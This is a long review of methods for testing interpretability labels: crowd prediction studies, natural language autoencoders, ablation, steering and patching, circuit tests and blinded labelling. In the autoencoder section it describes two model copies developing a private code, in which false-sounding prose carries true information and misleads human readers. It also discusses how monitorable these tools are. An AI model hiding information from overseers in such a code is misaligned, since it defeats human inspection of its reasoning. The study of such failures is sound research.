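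### People predicting activity from pictures

All these tests depend on the wording of a label. Researchers can avoid this by showing people a feature's top-activating examples and asking them to predict what else will activate it. Baer and colleagues found that some people can predict a system's decisions without correctly describing its rule, so people's predictions may reveal understanding that their labels would miss.

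In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well more than 1,900 crowd workers could predict the activity of 767 units from nine image networks. Workers saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. Thirty people did the task for each unit, and they received feedback after every answer.

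When the two new pictures came from the extremes of the unit's range, workers chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest and largest networks were no easier to predict than one from almost a decade earlier. Computer-generated pictures, designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped workers less than real photographs did.

The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by keeping the same reference pictures but choosing slightly less extreme new pictures, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's range. Accuracy fell sharply, almost to chance for the computer-generated references. People had learned to recognise extreme cases but could infer little from them about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

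The harder task would be unfair if the extreme pictures activated a unit for a different reason from the moderate ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes a different reason less likely, although two kinds of input can also produce a smooth curve when their activations overlap.

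Labels may predict activity poorly partly because neurons are a poor unit to label. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with features from learned dictionaries, including sparse autoencoders, in two image networks. Across three experiments, 481 people were consistently better at recognising a common pattern and generalising it to new images with the dictionary features. The advantage grew in deeper layers. The poor results for neurons therefore don't directly apply to autoencoder features, although this comparison also relied on the most strongly activating images.

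### Machines that narrate activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Lek and colleagues tested for confabulation, describe a single vector of activations, whereas a feature label describes one feature across many inputs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each NLA from two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes the vector as input and generates a description. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from that description alone.

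Both copies first learn from summaries of text that another language model has written. After that, training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor gets close to the original vector. The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always guessing the mean vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

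A high score means that the verbalizer's text contains information about the activations. But the verbalizer is a fluent language model, and if it can decode only the topic, it may fill in the details with a plausible guess. Critics make the same charge against human labellers, and researchers can test it here by running the verbalizer thousands of times.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly level during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, one verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The researchers recommend reading a verbalizer's output for its themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true.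 However, they could check only claims about the text, whereas the tool is attractive mainly because it might reveal what the model is thinking.

When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three other models, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as the reconstructions improved. One source text said that a performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it invented three different names. Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which Zhang and Turner varied the descriptions an NLA first learns from. The resulting NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their claims were. If different explanations can accompany equally good reconstructions, a good reconstruction score gives little reason to believe any one of them.

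In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's prose to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. Paraphrasing the prose made little difference, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the prose's general meaning.

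The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test misses many real effects. In a control where the activations were known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If it were equally insensitive to the specific claims, the true figure would be nearer 7%, which is still small. Dingeto also found that many of the missing details were largely absent from the activations, so the verbalizer could not have reported them correctly.

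False prose can still depend closely on the activations. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories with known contents. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed a private code, in which the reconstructor relied on a false phrase to recover something true. Such a phrase would have changed if the activations had, so it isn't a confabulation in Bernecker's sense, but it would still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the prose or translating it into French barely affected the reconstructions.

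Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes identifying which activation a description belongs to from telling whether the description is true. When descriptions were compared using an NLA's own reconstructor, an activation's own description beat those of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to a false one, the original won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is compatible with guessing. The test also depends on the original description being true, which is doubtful given how often these tools make false claims.

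Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue on philosophical grounds that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. They compare this to people's introspective reports, which may not match the process that governed their behaviour.

Even a true description may add nothing to what a reader could have guessed from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this on earlier tools by giving the original text, instead of the activations, to the model that writes the descriptions. The model did no worse on some common tests, so success on those tests is not evidence that a tool uses information from the activations.

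The latest results are more favourable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They phrased each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from an NLA's prose about a few of the model's own activations than from the document itself. This is hard to explain if the verbalizer was only guessing from the topic.

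The information was available in the documents, because Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the documents alone. Training may also have taught the verbalizer to mention clues about style that an ordinary copy of Qwen would leave out. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen trained to describe the documents directly, without access to the activations.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, the prose became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid errors by saying less, so a low rate of false claims is a good sign only if the prose remains informative.

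Their NLAs did not improve as easily at explaining behaviour. In one test, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether Qwen's answer changed, and a judge tried to predict the result from the NLA's text. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may carry little information about what Qwen would have answered without the square.

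## Do labels predict what happens when a feature is changed?

A label can correctly describe what activates a feature and still be wrong about what the feature does. For example, a feature might activate on every mention of Texas without affecting anything the model writes. Researchers have to test the feature's effect by changing it while the network is running and comparing the result with what they expected from the label.

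### Changing "Texas" inside a model

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They labelled groups of active features "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and proposed that the model first computes the state and then its capital. Researchers can test labels like these with three kinds of intervention.

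Ablation removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero, to test whether the model needs it. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version that pushed features below zero. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

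Steering amplifies a feature, often in text where it is normally inactive. This tests whether the feature pushes the output towards the concept in its label. For example, if someone amplifies a feature labelled "Texas" while the model writes about holidays, the model should start writing about holidays in Texas. If it writes about holidays at the seaside instead, the label is wrong about the feature's effect.

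Patching copies activity from one input into another, which tests the claim about what information the feature carries. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar. They repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the ablation, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it name California's capital instead.

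Swapping one feature for another can also support a label that sounds far-fetched. One feature, labelled as adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, also fired in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The researchers proposed that the model works out the publication year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. This explanation could easily have been a just-so story, but when they substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the explanation is right.

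### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron is probably the best-known case of a label being questioned. Radford and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of Amazon reviews, then trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from the network's activations. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier with and without that neuron. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on two collections of film reviews.

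| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

The neuron tracks sentiment very well on its own, but the classifier doesn't need it. On the first collection, most random sets of 100 neurons predicted sentiment better than the sentiment neuron did alone.

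Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs rather than ablating it inside a running network, and the new classifier could learn to use other neurons instead. Their result shows that the network also holds information about sentiment elsewhere, but not that the neuron has no effect on what the network writes. Radford and colleagues had found that they could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the neuron's value. These results can both be true if the neuron influences sentiment but is far from the only one that carries it, which is why it was a mistake to call it "the" sentiment neuron.

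### Covering part of a picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people who had studied what a unit responds to could predict the effect of changing the image, rather than the network. Crowd workers saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

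Most workers also had nine reference images for the unit. Some saw synthetic images designed to activate the unit as much as possible. Researchers had thought these were especially good at isolating what causes a unit to fire, because a photograph of a dog's eye usually also shows the rest of the dog, which makes it hard to tell which part the unit responds to. Others saw ordinary photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

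People shown synthetic images chose correctly 67% of the time, and people shown other kinds of reference scored 66% to 67%. But people with no reference images scored 60%, when guessing would give 50%. More than half of the improvement over guessing therefore came from general expectations about which parts of a photograph matter. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

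The squares had a fixed size, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered, and a few units were easy to predict. But the photographs activated each unit close to its maximum, where the pattern should be clearest. Someone who named a unit after looking at such images could feel they understood what activates it while relying mostly on what they already believed about photographs.

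### Planned rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyme is stronger evidence for the labels, because they predicted changes in whole lines of verse. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed words in the middle of the line as well as the final word, so that the line led naturally to "habit".

They then injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the model would have been unlikely to choose it without the injection. One of the examples listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the 70% may include close synonyms.

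The 70% measures how well the model responds to an injected plan, not how often it makes a plan of its own, since the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

Researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the intervention at each position of the prompt in four small models. In all seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme, it had an effect at only one position, as in Claude. In Claude that position was the line break, but in the small models it was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations.

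Random features also had their greatest effect at the last position in most trials, though the effect was much smaller. The single effective position may therefore show where any change most influences the next word. An earlier paper by Jacopin had described results like these as a replication of the Claude experiment, but they didn't support the same explanation, even though the graph had the same shape.

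Jacopin also steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. The injected word came out as the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme stayed the same. In a final test that used no features, Jacopin replaced the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

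Jacopin doesn't consider this a refutation, because the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the features came from a search for ones that promote rhyming words. Such a search could miss a feature that represents a plan. The final test avoids that problem, but its models are still far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Model size seems to affect planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models plan more successfully as they grow, but that they use little planning in couplets, even though the larger ones rhyme more than half the time. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. For the other models, it would be wrong to label these activations as what the model uses to plan the rhyme, even though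 they do contain it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results, with evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It also finds that steering can change the models' rhymes. The studies may disagree partly because steering can add a stronger signal than the model ever produces itself. A model may follow such a signal without normally relying on one.

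### Features that are clearer from their output

A label written from activating examples may fail these tests because what activates the feature has little to do with its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give two examples from Gemma 2. One feature fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature promotes "hair", but it doesn't promote the words that activate it most. When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

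Arad and colleagues scored thousands of features on how closely the words each feature promotes match its triggers, and on how much amplifying the feature makes those words more likely. Few features scored highly on both. Features in early layers mostly did well on the first measure, and those in late layers on the second. They also cite Paulo and colleagues' finding that labels which predict activity well are, on average, slightly worse at describing a feature's effects. Even when a label has a high detection score, researchers therefore still need to change the feature to test whether the label describes its effects.

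In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature's label predicts the text a model produces when that feature is steered. They steered the feature and two random others, then asked a language model which of the three sets of text matched the label. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the language model chose correctly 49% of the time when labels were based on activating examples, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the words a feature promotes raised this to 56%, and labels based on both kinds of evidence did better than either alone.

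Combining the input and output labels can also reveal a meaning that neither suggests alone. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The team compared both labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed tests on inputs and outputs. The two labels were similar for 41% of features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output label either was more general or described a different aspect of the feature.

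Estimates of how many features are better described by their output depend on what researchers count. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used the weights of two Gemma 2 models to find features that promote a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The table compares its estimate with two others.

| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
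| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Features with an input label that an output label would have improved on | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Liu and Deng | Features that promote a coherent group of words | 24% and 26% |
| Arad and colleagues | Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | About 40% |

Only Parkhamchuk and Payne judged which description was better, and with 50 features the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The other two figures include features whose inputs are just as easy to describe. Liu and Deng's figure also depends on thresholds they chose, but the effects seem real. Removing one of these features almost always changed the score of its main word more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last, so a single percentage for a whole model doesn't show how much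 the share varies between layers.

### Interventions that support a false story

An intervention can mislead researchers in either direction. If a network has a backup for the feature they remove, the output doesn't change, and they may conclude that the feature does nothing. Even in the Dallas example, the "Dallas" features had some influence on "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found what looks like redundancy among three features of a small Qwen model, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but filled with placeholders when all three were. A strict test detected this effect in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the model equally far in random directions.

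They conclude that the features are jointly necessary for writing with real content. But their method subtracts a fixed amount from the model's activity at every word, even where a feature is already inactive. The model may have failed because the subtraction put it in a state it never normally reaches, rather than because writing a recipe requires the concept of wonder.

The result also depends on the strength of the intervention, so a researcher who tried only one strength could find support for a label that fails at another. When the same researchers amplified the disclaimer feature, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though often incoherently. At twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared, although the label might have suggested there would be more of them. When the researchers suppressed a similar feature in Gemma 2, the model switched cleanly from disclaimers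 to a collective "we".

Many interventions also affect several behaviours. If researchers suppress an "honesty" feature and measure only honesty, they can't distinguish a specific effect from general damage to the model, so they also need to measure unrelated abilities. Lee and colleagues add that the same intervention often works on one input and fails on a similar one. They cite a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to web text.

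Makelov, Lange and Nanda described the subspace illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). It can arise when researchers patch a direction that combines several units. Suppose a tiny network copies its input to units A and C, while unit B always stays at zero. The output is 2B + C, so A has no effect on it, and the input affects the output only through C.

A researcher patches the direction that raises units A and B by equal amounts, using A + B as the reading along it. The reading is 1 for an input of 1 and 5 for an input of 5. To copy the reading of 5 into the run with an input of 1, the patch adds 2 to each unit.

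| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch used the information in A, which doesn't affect the output, to switch on B, which normally never changes. The output then matches exactly what the network gives for an input of 5, which wrongly suggests that the direction normally carries the input to the output. Patching A or B separately would have changed nothing. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in language models, including in a task where the model must identify who received something.

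Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed this in a reply published in 2024. They argued that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions. They also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

In the tiny network, at least, changing this direction does change the output, which is useful to know for someone who only wants to control the network. But the network doesn't normally send its input along this direction. Researchers can discover this by patching the parts separately, but only if they think to do so after an apparent success.

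### Testing a whole circuit

Claims about circuits need several tests, because a circuit can fail in more than one way. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three common expectations into statistical tests: the circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model, removing the circuit should take away the model's ability to perform the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts.

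The second test is especially hard to pass when a model has redundancy, because a backup elsewhere in the model will preserve some of the ability after the circuit is removed. Shi and colleagues therefore also proposed more lenient tests, which check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour better than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more damage than removing a random one.

They tested six published circuits. The two that researchers had written into a model by hand matched the ideal closely, so a circuit can pass the strict tests. The four discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Beating a random circuit is a useful minimum, but many wrong circuits could do that if they included a few of the right parts.

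## Does blind labelling help?

The tests described so far check a label after someone has written it. Blinding works earlier, by hiding anything that could lead the person writing or judging a label to expect a particular answer. This can keep people's hopes from influencing how they interpret the evidence, although it can't improve the evidence itself.

### What to hide from a labeller

Researchers can hide several kinds of information, and each affects a different bias.

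| Hidden information | Bias it can remove |
|---|---|
| Which network or method the feature came from | Expecting a trained network, or one's own new method, to have meaningful features |
| Which layer the feature is in | Expecting spelling in early layers and ideas in later ones |
| Which hypothesis the study is testing | Reading unclear excerpts as support for it |
| Who wrote the label | Defending one's own labels, or trusting a respected colleague's |
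| How active the feature was | Judging borderline examples so that they fit the label |

For example, a researcher looking for signs of deception in a language model might see excerpts about poker, a surprise party and a spy novel, and label the feature "deception". Someone who didn't know the purpose of the search might write "secrets", or decide there was no clear pattern.

Cammarata hid activation strength from himself when he sorted images for the curve detectors, but he still knew what the neuron was supposed to detect. The crowd workers who tested labels for Oikarinen and colleagues only marked whether a concept appeared in an image, so they had no indication of which answer would support the label.

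Hiding information can also make labels worse. Features in late layers are often easier to interpret from the words they promote than from the text that activates them, so a labeller who doesn't know the layer may look at the wrong evidence. One solution is to let the labeller see everything and blind only the person who judges the label.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how much blinding matters. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Both kinds of assessor judged nearly all the patients, so differences between the patients can't explain much of the result.

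The researchers compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the ratio from blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which the researchers describe as an exaggeration of 36%. In a later analysis of 43 pooled trials, the estimated exaggeration was 29%, with an interval of 8% to 45%.

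A few biased judgements can have a large effect. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and 100 don't, and blinded assessors count 40 failures in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50) ≈ 0.67. If unblinded assessors count six of the 40 treated failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to (34/66) / (50/50) ≈ 0.52. That is 23% lower, although the assessors disagree about only 3% of the patients. In the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results.

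In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. So even if two people who rate features agree on most of them, the ratings could still have a bias that matters if the few disagreements mostly favour one side.

Other studies of blinding in medicine have found less effect. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials that used blinded assessors with different trials of similar treatments that didn't. They found no average difference in estimated treatment effects, even for subjective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports the same for drug side effects. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of both kinds, including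 Moustgaard and colleagues' study.

| Source | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials, three studies pooled | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, 12 studies pooled | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
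| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Between trials, side effects | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

A ratio of 1 means blinding made no difference. Comparisons between trials are less reliable, because blinded and unblinded trials may differ in other ways and papers often describe their blinding poorly. Researchers may also try harder to blind trials when they expect bias, which would hide some of the benefit of blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that such problems could explain their result, but they also take seriously the possibility that blinding matters less than people think.

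The within-trial comparisons are more convincing, though trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors may not be typical. Hróbjartsson and colleagues included mainly subjective outcomes, so their figure wouldn't apply to an objective outcome such as the number of deaths. Interpretability researchers could easily run a similar comparison by giving the same features to blinded and unblinded labellers.

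### Biology and physics

Biologists blind their work less often than medical researchers do. In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) matched blind experiments in evolutionary biology with similar nonblind ones. Effects were about 27% larger in the nonblind studies, which had the larger effect in 53 of 83 pairs. The team also ran an automated search of thousands of other papers. Nonblind papers reported a higher proportion of significant results, but their exact p-values were no lower on average.

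Holman and colleagues caution that none of this proves that a lack of blinding caused the differences. They also describe an older experiment that gives better evidence of cause. Experimenters gave students ordinary rats at random, but told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The students who thought they had good rats recorded better performance.

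*Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites a similar gap in animal studies of multiple sclerosis, where effects were about 40% larger without blinded assessment. It acknowledges that blinding could in principle make effects look too small, since nobody knows their true size. But it argues that this is unlikely, because people tend to see what they expect and unblinded studies consistently find larger effects.

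These percentages don't carry over directly to feature labels. But *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists four conditions that make observations more prone to bias: an unclear definition of what the observer is measuring, a subject that is hard to perceive, a need for subjective judgement, and an observer with an interest in the result. At least three of these usually hold when a researcher decides whether a feature from their own autoencoder is "interpretable".

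Physicists have blinded the analysis of data as well as its collection. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recall that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to published values than their margins of error would predict. A likely explanation is that researchers looked harder for mistakes when a result surprised them.

In a blind analysis, a computer program alters the data so that researchers can't see the real result while they choose methods and fix errors. For example, it might add a secret number to every measurement and remove it only when the analysis is complete. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends the practice to psychologists, points out that it needs at least two parties, one to hide the result and another to design the analysis.

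Interpretability researchers could use blind analysis when they compare two kinds of autoencoder. A colleague would rename them A and B, and the team would decide which features to exclude and how to score the labels before learning which autoencoder was their own. MacCoun and Perlmutter add that blinding exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which can lead to new ideas as well as closer scrutiny of the method. They support blind analysis with arguments and examples, which don't show how much bias it removes.

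### Blinded ratings of features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested whether the features an autoencoder found in a one-layer language model were easier to interpret than the model's neurons. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a mixture of features and neurons blind.

For each feature or neuron, Jermyn saw examples from 11 equal intervals of its activation range, so that the strongest examples wouldn't dominate. He based an interval's score on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the words that the feature or neuron promoted. In total, he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

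The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form even a hypothesis about it. He often found no explanation when the examples covered the whole range and the scoring allowed that result, which is some evidence against the idea that researchers will find a story in anything.

Still, Jermyn was the only rater and an author of the study. He may also have guessed which items were neurons, because neurons tend to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The team then looked at features from a version of the model with shuffled weights, and couldn't think of sensible interpretations for any that responded to more than one token. They don't describe this check as blinded, and blinding would have been especially valuable here because someone who knows a network is random may give up on its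 features sooner.

Colin and colleagues tested what online participants could recognise instead of relying on one author's ratings. One of the two image networks was easier to interpret, but the difference appeared only when participants saw dictionary features instead of neurons. If the researchers had tested only neurons, blinding the participants more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed it.

### Finding the odd one out

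An intruder test removes the label. Chang and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. A person might see "violin", "cello", "senate", "flute" and "trumpet" and have to pick the one that doesn't belong. If people can't find the intruder, the topic probably has no theme they can recognise.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to features from four layers of a small language model. The rater sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Markers show which tokens activated the feature. In the intruder, a similar number of random tokens are marked, so the rater can't identify it by its lack of markers.

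Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the other excerpts came from the top of the activation range, they found it 78% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, generally scored lower, but it did well and badly on much the same features, with a correlation of 0.85 between its scores and theirs.

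The raters had an interest in the method working, but this matters less here than in a rating study, where a generous rater can give a vague label a high score. Being generous doesn't help a rater find more intruders, and neither does inventing a theme, unless the theme happens to exclude the right excerpt.

The test can also show whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In one version, all five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different strength from the other four. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, nobody should have done much better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating excerpt among the strongest ones 51% of the time. A label written only from the strongest excerpts could therefore miss a difference that a language model can detect.

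A researcher needs many trials to judge a single feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used between 24 and 54 for each of 141 features from a protein model. At p < 0.05, 61 features beat chance, compared with about seven expected if none had a recognisable pattern. The paper used a stricter standard, counting a feature as interpretable only if the intruder was found in at least half the trials.

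However, a high score on an intruder test shows only that the activating excerpts have something in common, not that any particular label is right or that the network learned the pattern. A rater may find the intruder because its markers fall on words that make no sense together, without working out what the other four excerpts share. Raters would also find the intruder very easily for a feature from a random network that always fires on "vegetables".

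### Mixing in features from a random network

A blinded labeller could help show whether the network learned the pattern. Researchers would train one autoencoder on a language model and another of the same kind on a copy of the model with random weights. A program would fill a queue of 20 features, tossing a fair coin for each place to choose which autoencoder to draw from. It would remove each feature's number, its layer and anything else that revealed its source.

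The labeller would read excerpts from the feature's whole activation range and write a label or "no clear pattern". They would then say whether the feature came from the trained network or the random one. The program would save all 20 answers before revealing any of the sources.

Someone who was only guessing would have an even chance of being right each time. The probability of getting at least 15 right is

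P(15 or more) = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. The chance of getting at least 14 right is about 0.06, so 15 is the lowest score that would be significant at the usual 5% level. The separate coin tosses matter because a labeller who knew there were exactly ten features of each kind could use earlier answers to improve later guesses.

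Suppose the coin flips select 11 features from the trained network and nine from the random one. The labeller correctly identifies the source of nine of the 11 and six of the nine, or 15 of 20 in total. If accepting a feature means believing that it came from the trained network, then t in the acceptance-rate criterion is 9/11 ≈ 0.82 and f is 3/9 ≈ 0.33. The labeller passes but still attributes a third of the random network's features to the trained one. With so few features, both rates are rough estimates.

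A failure would also need careful interpretation, because a labeller who does better than chance can still fail. A labeller who is right 80% of the time would get at least 15 right in about four tests out of five, but one who is right 70% of the time would do so in only about two out of five. With 40 features and a threshold of 26, the 70% labeller would pass about four times out of five, and someone guessing would still pass only about 4% of the time.

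A labeller could also pass by using a shortcut. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly respond to one or a few tokens, so it might be enough to answer "random" whenever a feature always responds to the same word. Researchers could prevent this by choosing features from the trained and random networks that spread their activity over a similar number of tokens. If the labeller then did no better than guessing, the excerpts alone would not justify saying that the trained network had learned the concepts named in its features' labels.

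The same labellers could return the next day for the swap test described earlier.

### Biases that blinding doesn't remove

A blinded labeller can still invent a pattern. The language model that labelled a random network's "hand" feature as being about human action could add that interpretation without knowing where the feature came from. Blinding removes a reason to prefer one interpretation over another, but a labeller who expects every set of excerpts to have a theme will probably still find one. The queue should therefore include some features for which "no clear pattern" is the right answer.

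Blinding can also fail if people recognise what the researchers have hidden. In a 2018 acupuncture study whose sham needles didn't pierce the skin, 68% of patients and 83% of acupuncturists correctly identified which treatment they had received or given. Experts in interpretability may recognise a familiar model's features, or a colleague's way of writing labels. Researchers can check for this by asking labellers to guess the source and explain how they could tell. A correct guess isn't a problem if the labeller recognised the trained network because its features are more meaningful, since the study was meant to detect that difference.

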